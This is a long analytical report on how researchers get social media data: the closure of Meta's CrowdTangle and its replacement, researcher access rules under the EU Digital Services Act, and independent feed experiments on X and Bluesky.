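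In April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call that Facebook was breaking up their team. The company moved CrowdTangle under its integrity group, which dealt with misinformation and hate speech, and reassigned some staff. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) traces the decision to a year-long fight among executives over how much Facebook should reveal. Facebook said it was combining the tool with its other integrity and transparency work, but current and former employees said CrowdTangle was making the company look bad, according to SFist's *Facebook is dismantling CrowdTangle* (2021).

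Much of the evidence about motives comes through Roose, whose own lists were part of the dispute. The email, which is more direct, shows that Facebook's staff considered publicity when discussing which figures to release, but it can't show how much publicity mattered in the decision to break up the team.

Silverman and others from his team left in late 2021. Facebook stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users, and AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* describes a buggy tool that had gone 16 months without an update. Silverman did not attribute all of the company's reluctance to embarrassment, and told Poynter (2022) that transparency takes substantial resources and carries legal and privacy risks because the rules on sharing data are often unclear.

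### Missing posts from January 2021

In 2021, researchers at New York University and Université Grenoble Alpes found that CrowdTangle was missing tens of thousands of posts from around the time of the 6 January Capitol riot, according to *Thousands of posts around January 6 riots go missing* (Scott, 2021). The posts included personal updates, news articles and possible incitement to violence, and had been unavailable in the tool since at least May. Facebook said it had accidentally removed them from the tool because of a technical limit, had since addressed the problem, and had kept the posts on Facebook itself throughout. Politico, however, estimated that scores were still missing from the tool.

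Nothing public suggests that Facebook hid these posts on purpose, and the mix of harmless and damaging material fits an accident better. But because of the fault, anyone studying Facebook's response to the riot might have concluded that Facebook or the post's author had deleted a post that was only missing from CrowdTangle. Laura Edelson, one of the New York University researchers, said in NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool* that users had assumed they were getting all the public content from the pages CrowdTangle covered.

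News of the missing posts broke eight days before Facebook's error in the link dataset became public. Outsiders found both mistakes, but CrowdTangle was easier to check because its users could look at the same public posts on Facebook.

### The closure and Meta's reasons

Meta announced in November 2023 that it planned to close CrowdTangle, and in March 2024 it set the closing date as 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Dozens of organisations asked Meta to wait until January 2025. Silverman signed one of the letters, and 56,000 people signed a petition, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. A bipartisan group of American lawmakers also asked for a delay, and the European Commission opened proceedings that partly concerned the closure. Meta added election dashboards for each EU country but kept to its date.

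Nick Clegg called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" that measured only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice", because it could not show reach. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, showed how many people had viewed a post. Meta said in its closing notice that ending CrowdTangle would let it focus resources on the library, which it had designed to meet its own privacy and security standards and new legal duties to share data.

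These are good reasons to build the library but weaker reasons to close CrowdTangle in August 2024. A duty to give researchers one tool doesn't prevent a company from offering another, and the letters asked for only about five more months. CrowdTangle had degraded partly because Meta had stopped investing in it. Still, running two systems costs money and staff time, and Meta gave more notice than the thirty days in its Social Science One contract.

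### What replaced it

The library covers more accounts and more kinds of data than CrowdTangle did, but fewer people can use it and they can take less away. By 2026 the main differences were these:

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Academics, journalists, fact-checkers, election officials, businesses | Researchers at universities and at nonprofits that do research |
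| Commercial newsrooms | Admitted | Excluded |
| Place of analysis | The user's own computer, if preferred | A web tool for searches; a secure system for analysis through the API |
| Export | Posts and interaction counts | Posts from large or verified accounts; otherwise results, but no raw data |
| Facebook accounts covered | Mostly large public pages and groups | Pages, public groups and events, and public profiles that are verified or have 100 or more followers |
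| Views | Videos only | Posts generally |
| Comments | Counts only | Counts and text |

The library also covers all business and creator accounts on Instagram, other Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 100 followers, and public WhatsApp channels. In *Get access*, Meta promises not to review manuscripts before publication if the research is based only on the library. That is more generous than the Social Science One contract, which allowed a limited review.

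Researchers have to apply for access through a portal run by Meta. A French secure data centre, CASD, reviews the application in two to three weeks, and Meta typically takes another two to three weeks to process it. Commercial newspapers can't apply. Meta pointed them to its business analytics and to outside companies. In 2026 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and others began using Arbiter, an AI tool that gathers posts from APIs, academic datasets and data-scraping firms, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle*.

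Academics who want to write their own programs must choose between two secure systems. Meta's is free. The other belongs to SOMAR, the social media archive at the University of Michigan, and costs a new team $1,000 plus $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year. A team with little money therefore has a reason to do its analysis on the computers of the company it is studying. Neither system lets researchers export raw data, according to SOMAR's *FAQ*.

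Before the closure, Proof News, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute compared CrowdTangle with its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Their investigation, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*, found that the library had fewer features on eleven key topics. Users could not track a post's performance over time, for example, or link directly to it. Giglietto's disinformation project had used CrowdTangle to detect accounts that shared links in a coordinated way, and sent the results to fact-checkers automatically three times a day. The library did not allow such exports, and it would not have allowed Roose's daily lists either.

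Some of these criticisms are now out of date. Lena Frischlich of the University of Southern Denmark, an early tester, said Meta's developers had made substantial changes after talking to researchers, such as adding comments. The library now has dashboards and lets users build lists of accounts to follow. But most newsrooms still can't use it, and newsrooms had produced some of the findings that embarrassed Meta most.

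### How much of Instagram could researchers find?

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen tested how much of what users see is available to researchers. They ran two sockpuppets, automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. One browsed Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election, and the other TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election. Over more than 200 hours, software saved over 4,000 posts and all the data the platforms sent to the browser. Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer searched for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API.

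On TikTok, the researchers could look up each video by its identification number. Meta's library uses different numbers from Instagram, so they had to find each post by searching for the account and then for the wording of the caption. They checked by hand any post that had no caption or the same caption as another post.

They report that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Much of the accompanying information was also missing. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data, of which the library's API provided 100 and its web tool 14. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields recorded whether Meta had restricted sharing or detected AI-generated content.

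The Instagram figure of 50% is a poor guide to the library's coverage today. It matches the share of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which was once Meta's cut-off. Meta lowered the cut-off to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. By the paper's calculation, the current cut-off would exclude only 2.5% of the posts, although researchers would still lose others to deletion and other restrictions. Two accounts with a political slant also can't represent everything people see on Instagram and TikTok.

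Other limits now matter more, including the weekly cap of 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments on the library's API. Each of the ten most-discussed posts in the two feeds had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments, so a single post could use up the week's allowance. Deleted posts are also a problem, with 23% of the TikTok posts no longer online by early March 2025. Political posts made up a tenth of that feed, and only 54% of them were still online, compared with 79% of the rest.

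The audit also appears to conflict with Meta's terms, which prohibit automated collection and require written approval to combine the library's data with other data. Bekavac and Mayer argue that testing the library's completeness requires both automated collection and combining its data with other data.

### Which studies stopped?

The most-cited evidence of harm is a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran three months before the closure. Of 36 respondents, 32 expected the closure to hinder their work, and one academic institution said it would probably stop working with Facebook data. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that eleven had applied for the library and four had been given access. The survey is weak evidence of the closure's actual effects because the sample was tiny, people with a grievance were probably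 more likely to answer, and respondents were making predictions.

*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle from early 2022. Because the team had data from before Meta blocked news in Canada in August 2023, it could measure the ban's effect. Engagement fell by about 64% on the Facebook pages of national news outlets and by about 85% on those of local outlets. The project's Facebook data stopped on the day CrowdTangle closed. The team could not build an alternative in time, and the Meta Content Library did not fit its system because the data had to stay in a clean room. This is strong evidence that the closure interrupted one project, though the team still hoped to fill the gap of about five months in its data.

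Some earlier studies would be hard to repeat even with access to the library. Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group, collected posts from 2,551 American news publishers around the 2020 election and estimated how much more engagement the deleted ones would have received had they stayed up. A team repeating this would have to keep posts after they disappeared from Facebook, but Meta's secure system clears researchers' local files every month, and SOMAR requires them to delete removed posts every 180 days. Both exempt approved research on systemic risks in the EU, but a study of American publishers would probably not qualify.

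The Italian coronavirus study did not publish its data. Other academics had to request them from the platform, which became impossible when CrowdTangle closed. Someone could search the Meta Content Library for the same keywords, but would miss any posts deleted since the study and could not share the results with another team.

Nobody seems to have counted the projects abandoned when CrowdTangle closed, the way Murtfeldt and colleagues counted Twitter studies. A UK taskforce reported in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). But the taskforce looked at several platforms, so its finding can't show how much of the difficulty comes from CrowdTangle's closure.

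### Depending on a free tool

Facebook had bought CrowdTangle as a product for publishers, and outsiders turned it into research infrastructure. Fact-checkers connected their alerts to it, and academics designed studies that would need it for years. As more people used it, it benefited the public more, but someone was also more likely to find something that embarrassed Facebook. The company paid for the tool and took the bad publicity, but had no duty to the people who had built on it. A company in that position can close a tool simply because it would rather spend the money elsewhere, even if it isn't hostile to research. An AI developer might do the same when it retires a model that academics are still studying.

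CrowdTangle's three-year decline also caused problems. Researchers had a reason to stay because they could still log in, but fewer engineers were fixing faults in the data. Researchers might have found it easier to plan around a clear closing date in 2021.

Meta can change the library too. It has lowered the follower cut-off twice. Both changes helped researchers, but if they counted the posts on a topic before a change, they can't compare that count with one made afterwards. Meta could also raise the cut-off, unless the law stops it.

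## Does a legal right to data work better than permission?

In the European Union, Meta no longer has a free choice about sharing data with researchers, because the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, gives them a right to some of it. The right covers services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large" because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. There were 28 such services after the additions of August 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

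Article 40 of the Act treats public and non-public data differently. Under paragraph 12, researchers at universities and nonprofits can get publicly accessible data, such as posts that anyone can read. They apply to the company, which judges whether they qualify. Under paragraph 4, only vetted researchers can get non-public data, such as the history of what a feed recommended to each user. A national regulator, rather than the company, vets these researchers, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre.

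In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). A study of an American election would be unlikely to qualify.

### How a vetted request works

Suppose a political scientist in Hamburg wants to know whether Instagram's recommendations favoured one party before a German election. She can apply through an online portal to either the German or the Irish regulator, but the Irish regulator makes the final decision because Meta has its European base in Ireland. It also decides for most of the other large platforms, since they are based there too.

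The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, declare that she is independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose her funding and commit to publishing her results free of charge. She must also explain why she needs the data and how she will protect them. The regulator then has 80 working days, about four months, to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.

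If the regulator approves, it sends Meta a "reasoned request", a formal demand that states what data Meta must provide, how, and by when. It also publishes a summary of the request, so the public can see that it exists. In Social Science One, Facebook had no deadline, and outsiders learned of the delays only when the academics or their funders chose to report them.

Meta then has fifteen days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another fifteen days. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can change how a researcher gets the data, for example by requiring her to use a secure system, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. Facebook could intervene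 in Social Science One on much broader grounds.

If Meta still objects, it can request mediation at its own expense, but the regulator need not take part. Mediation can last at most 40 working days, and if it fails, the regulator's decision stands. A request that took the full time at every stage would need about eight months, unless the regulator extended the first stage or Meta went to court.

| | Social Science One | Vetted access under the DSA |
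|---|---|---|
| Who approves researchers | The project's academics | A national regulator |
| Who decides on the data | Facebook | The regulator, after hearing the company's objections |
| Grounds for refusing data | Open-ended | The company lacks the data, or sharing them would create serious security or confidentiality risks |
| Deadline for the company | None | A date set in the reasoned request |
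| Review of draft papers | Thirty days, for confidential information and personal data | No general right, though the regulator can set confidentiality terms |
| Cost of refusing | Bad publicity | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Six per cent of Meta's 2023 revenue would be about $8 billion.

The delegated act also addresses the legal risk that held up Social Science One. A reasoned request legally obliges a company to share the data, and a legal obligation is a valid basis for processing personal information under the GDPR. Companies now face legal risk if they refuse as well as if they share.

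Other provisions would have helped researchers with their problems at Facebook. A company must supply codebooks, logs of changes and any other documentation researchers need to understand the data. It can't restrict standard analytical tools or make researchers delete data on a schedule, unless the regulator included those terms in the request. The delegated act's examples of data include what individual users saw, the results of a company's own tests of new features, and logs of changes to its moderation systems. Outsiders lacked such logs when they tried to work out what Facebook's break-glass measures did in 2020.

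But the right covers only data, so academics can't use it to make a company run an experiment. They could request the results of a test Meta had already run on its feed. In the 2020 election study, Meta agreed to switch users to a chronological feed, and the right would not have let academics force it to do so.

### Public data and the fine against X

Researchers have had the right to public data since 2023. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, they encountered inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had broken the rule with burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Both companies could respond before any ruling. As of May 2026, the only fine the Commission had reported for breaking the rules on research data was against X,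 formerly Twitter.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. X had defined eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and banned independent data collection in its terms of service. X argued that some of the data were confidential, but it was selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

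The decision left other companies fewer excuses for refusing researchers data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision established that a platform can't use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data with automated tools). The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk".

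In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised eligible researchers free access and faster decisions, and agreed to change its terms on scraping. It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan despite that judgment.

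Facebook never paid anything for delivering Social Science One's data late, so the fine is a real change. But enforcement has been slow. If X meets its deadline, researchers will get proper access in January 2027, more than three years after the right took effect. Someone who wanted to study X during the European elections of June 2024 can't collect posts that have since disappeared.

Bekavac and Palmieri also doubt that open applications will be enough. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and the DSA does not define "publicly accessible". X's new terms will stop forbidding scraping without permitting it, so X could still block scrapers by technical means. Bekavac's earlier audit found that Meta's and TikTok's research tools omitted many posts that users saw. He and Palmieri want X's auditor to compare the data researchers get with what users see, because auditors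 under the DSA have mostly checked that procedures exist. They add that X replaced its auditor after the firm wrote a critical report.

The missing definition also affects Meta's library. If Meta raised the follower cut-off again, it could argue that posts from small accounts were never "publicly accessible" in the legal sense. The Commission could disagree and fine Meta, but researchers would lose access to those posts in the meantime.

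### Forty-nine applications

The right to non-public data has produced much less. It was supposed to take effect on 17 February 2024, but the delegated act did not come into force until 29 October 2025. This twenty-month delay was as long as the one at Social Science One, although Facebook's lawyers did not control the timetable this time.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, applied on the original date for data on chatbots before the European elections. It applied again in the first week of the new rules, this time for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stopped at the summary. Google has those figures, and an outsider can't produce them by running test searches.

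By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that a Commission official had confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained data. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarised a mid-September conference talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not approved any applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) stated earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch had announced only that it had applied.

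| Vetted applications | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 49 | 19 May 2026 |
| Approved | 0 | 16 September 2026 |
| Data delivered | 0 | 16 September 2026 |

If the regulator had kept to 80 working days, it would have answered an application from the first week by about the end of February 2026. Weller attributed the wait partly to regulators, who ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval, and partly to the demands on researchers, who must assess the privacy risks, meet formal security standards and file a separate application for each platform. These requirements protect users, but they also favour universities with lawyers and data-protection staff.

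Companies have caused little of this delay, because the regulator must approve an application before the company receives a formal request. Nobody yet knows how often companies will object, or whether regulators will still insist on access when they do. Academics now wait for officials instead of Facebook's lawyers, but officials too risk more blame for approving a request that leads to a privacy breach than for taking another month.

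Scholars disagree about what the slow start means. The political communication scholars De Vreese and Tromble, in *Moving targets, moving politics*, argue that the friction shows binding regulation is starting to affect companies, and they urge colleagues not to give up. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* is more pessimistic about the framework. De Vreese and Tromble's reading fits the case of X, which resisted, paid a fine and then agreed to change, but it fits the vetted applications less well, since regulators had not yet required any company to hand over data.

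For non-public data, permission has produced better results so far. Social Science One eventually delivered its dataset, and the 2020 election study ran its experiments. Facebook could move quickly, at least in principle, because it needed only its own approval. The legal route offers better terms, but researchers have not yet obtained any non-public data through it.

### What counts as "data"?

Even after a researcher is approved, she and the company may disagree about which data she has a right to. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", although both define many other terms. She examined ten submissions that companies made to the Commission in late 2024, covering 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, and the companies' later catalogues of available data.

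Companies tended to define "data" narrowly. Amazon and Booking.com wanted it to mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to sharing raw data at all. Meta argued that it should not have to create new data, for example by building software to record something it did not already track, and questioned whether researchers were competent to handle the material. Annabell thinks these positions together favour tables of numbers over the documents and individual cases that many social scientists study.

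Meta's argument about new data is stronger than the others. A duty to hand over records is different from a duty to build a measuring system, and the Act lets companies object to a request when they lack access to the data. But a company could describe almost any request as one for new data, because even a simple table requires an engineer to combine existing records. Amazon and Booking.com's definition is hard to reconcile with the delegated act, whose examples include moderation processes and archives of moderated content. Regulators have not yet had to settle such a dispute.

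The catalogues are meant to solve the problem Wagner observed in the 2020 election study, where academics could request only the data they knew about. *Seeing in the dark* similarly argues that researchers who can't see inside a platform can't specify narrowly what they need, so regulators should interpret the Article 40 right broadly. So far the catalogues vary widely. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to datasets and APIs they already offered, while Zalando, a German online fashion shop, offered the widest range, including feature tests and moderation documents. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers can request data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that it exists.

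### What can researchers request from OpenAI?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that it was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, which include those in Article 40.

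The label "search engine" is a compromise. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but it defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can do that. However, many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions.

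Researchers have the best case for data about search. From January, a vetted researcher studying a systemic risk, such as harm to media pluralism, could request records of how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites sources, or of how often users click through to a newspaper. She could also request the results of OpenAI's tests of new search features. The Irish regulator would probably decide on her application, because OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company. If she applied in early January and the regulator took its full 80 working days, OpenAI would receive the request in about May.

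Ordinary conversations are harder to classify. A researcher worried about teenagers who confide in ChatGPT would want logs of long personal chats, most of which have nothing to do with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would strengthen a request for such logs. OpenAI could respond that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. Chat logs are also more revealing than public posts, so a regulator that approved the request might allow analysis only on a secure system.

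ChatGPT may have little public data to study, because it writes each answer for one user, whereas thousands of people can see the same post on a social network. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It is unclear whether that includes the answers ChatGPT gives to a researcher's automated questions. If it does, the decision against X suggests that OpenAI could not use its terms to forbid an eligible researcher from collecting them. OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT.

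Much of what AI evaluators want lies further away:

- **Model weights and training data.** The delegated act's examples include neither. The list is not exhaustive, so a researcher could apply, but she would have to show that studying a risk to the EU required them, and OpenAI could object on grounds of security and trade secrets.
- **Unreleased models and training checkpoints.** Article 40 concerns risks from a service that people in the EU use. A model that OpenAI has never put into ChatGPT is not part of that service, although results from testing a planned feature might be.
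- **Other developers' models.** The designation covers ChatGPT alone. A researcher who wants the same data from another chatbot has no such right until the Commission designates it.

Under Article 40, a vetted researcher could apply for European records like those behind OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI would need a recognised reason to object. But the article would not have helped anyone obtain the o3 checkpoints that Apollo Research and OpenAI used to study reward-seeking. Regulators have broader powers and can require a company to explain its algorithms, but they use those powers to enforce the law and need not share what they learn with academics.

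OpenAI could contest the designation in court. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon both lost such cases in the EU's General Court and have appealed.

### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Neither the UK nor the United States gives researchers a comparable right yet. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create a system of access for research on online safety, but ministers have not yet decided how it would work. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes the recommendations of a government-funded taskforce whose report she led. The taskforce recommends an independent body, set up by law, that would obtain data from platforms and pass them to researchers, so academics would not need to negotiate with each company. It expects this to take years and wants clearer rules in the meantime for scraping and for people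 who donate their own data. In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require platforms to share data with researchers, but Congress has not passed it.

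## What can researchers find out without the company's cooperation?

Between 2023 and early 2025, before vetted researchers in the EU could request non-public data, several teams ran social media experiments that didn't require consent from a company or regulator. Two of the teams tested feeds on X and found effects on political attitudes, though the 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram had not found such effects.

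An outsider can't alter a company's systems but can pay volunteers to change how they use a platform. Allcott (2024) describes an early example in which his team recruited people through Facebook advertisements, paid them to deactivate their accounts and used software to check whether their profiles were still up. The 2020 study later used the same approach on a larger scale with Meta's help.

Browser extensions allow finer changes. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, explains that the extension intercepts the posts a platform sends to a volunteer's browser and reorders them before she sees them. The platform does not have to do anything. The main independent methods differ in what they can reach:

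| Method | What researchers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | How a changed feed affects volunteers | Phone apps, and posts the platform never sent to the browser |
| Built-in setting | The effect of a choice the platform already offers | Any design the platform does not offer |
| Data donation | What volunteers saw and did, from their own records | People who refuse to share |
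| Automated test accounts | What the platform shows an invented user | Effects on real people |
| Scraping public pages | What public accounts post | Who saw the posts |

Studying a platform without the company's cooperation takes money or carries risk. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) told the British regulator in its *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025) that getting a good sample of donated data takes a lot of time and money, and that scraping can cause legal and ethical problems. It suggested that regulators make platforms build donation tools, since European privacy law already gives users a right to move their data elsewhere.

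### Hiding hostile posts on X

During the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that this changed how much people disliked the other party, which is what "affective polarization" means. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

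A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then changed the treated groups' feeds for the next seven. In an experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut the treated group's exposure by 91%. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%.

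Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in American polarisation. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the team had predicted, which makes a chance result less likely. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

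The extension could reorder only the posts X had already sent, so to add hostile posts, the team had to take them from other participants' feeds. The computer scientist Gayo Avello called the work excellent but noted that it covered only people who used X in a browser and were willing to have their experience altered.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the method on a larger scale, testing five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reputable outlets. Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations among 9,386 participants, and the gap between people's feelings for the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the team found no effect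 on news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence.

Working independently of the platforms also took the project a lot of work. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half met the conditions for the analysis, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The extension did not work in phone apps, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds there. Jigsaw, a Google unit, partly funded two of the five rankings, so the project was independent of the platforms it tested but not of the industry.

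### Switching X's algorithm on

X already lets users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this setting for an experiment in the summer of 2023. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 finished.

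About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The team could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm off, as in the 2020 study, and also of switching it on.

Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, participants who had it switched on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party or which party they supported.

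The team found a plausible reason for the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. If they later switched back, they would still see those activists, because a chronological feed shows the accounts a person follows. Someone who had used the algorithm for years may therefore already follow the accounts that influenced her, and switching it off would not remove them.

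This explanation is persuasive but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants began with the chronological feed. They had chosen it, and they were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control.

The researchers also acknowledge the limits of working without X. They had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. They also had too few participants to test reliably whether the effects differed between groups. Only 599 people, about 12%, ran an extension that recorded their feed at the end of the study. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling the researchers, as Facebook did in 2020 with its break-glass measures. An outside team is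 less likely than Meta's partners to hear about such a change.

### Building a feed for Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network, publishes its code and lets anyone build a feed that others can use. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this to run an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, published in *Nature* as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They could design the ranking themselves and track which feed each participant viewed. The team studying X could track this for only a few participants.

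Researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. The control group had a chronological feed. A second group had a feed that imitated X and Meta by favouring posts likely to attract engagement. The third group's feed reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

The engagement-based feed showed people more outrage and politics than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the largest increases were roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% rise in political posts after the election. People with the engagement-based feed also thought others in their network disliked the opposing party more. They misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts,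 but the university's two accounts differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated this. The feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

The redesigned feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election participants enjoyed Bluesky more with it. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the new algorithm did not bore people into leaving. The study is weak evidence for that claim, because participants had agreed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the engagement-based feed was the team's imitation of a commercial algorithm.

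### Did independence change the answer?

| | 2020 study, chronological feed | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Brady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook and Instagram | X | X | Bluesky |
| Year | 2020 | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Treatment | Three months | One week | Seven weeks | Eight weeks |
| What changed | Algorithm switched off | Fewer or more hostile posts | Algorithm switched off or on | Engagement-based or redesigned feed |
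| Main political result | No significant change in polarisation | Feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 degrees | Views moved right when the algorithm was switched on | People thought their network more hostile to the other side |

Studies done without the company's cooperation do not always contradict those done with it. Gauthier and colleagues made the same change as the 2020 study, switching the algorithm off, and got much the same result without any help from X. They also found no effect on polarisation in either direction. This supports the 2020 finding, though on another platform and in another year. Gayo Avello, however, pointed out that the results of Piccardi and colleagues appear to contradict those of a study that had the platform's approval, which comes close to suggesting that researchers find effects when the company is not involved.

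The new effects came from different treatments or different questions. Piccardi and colleagues sorted individual posts by their content, which no experiment in the 2020 study did. Gauthier and colleagues asked about current events, and people may change their minds about those more easily than about which party they dislike. The Bluesky team mainly studied what people saw and what they believed about others. One of its results matched the 2020 study, in which people on Facebook also saw more uncivil content with the algorithm than without it.

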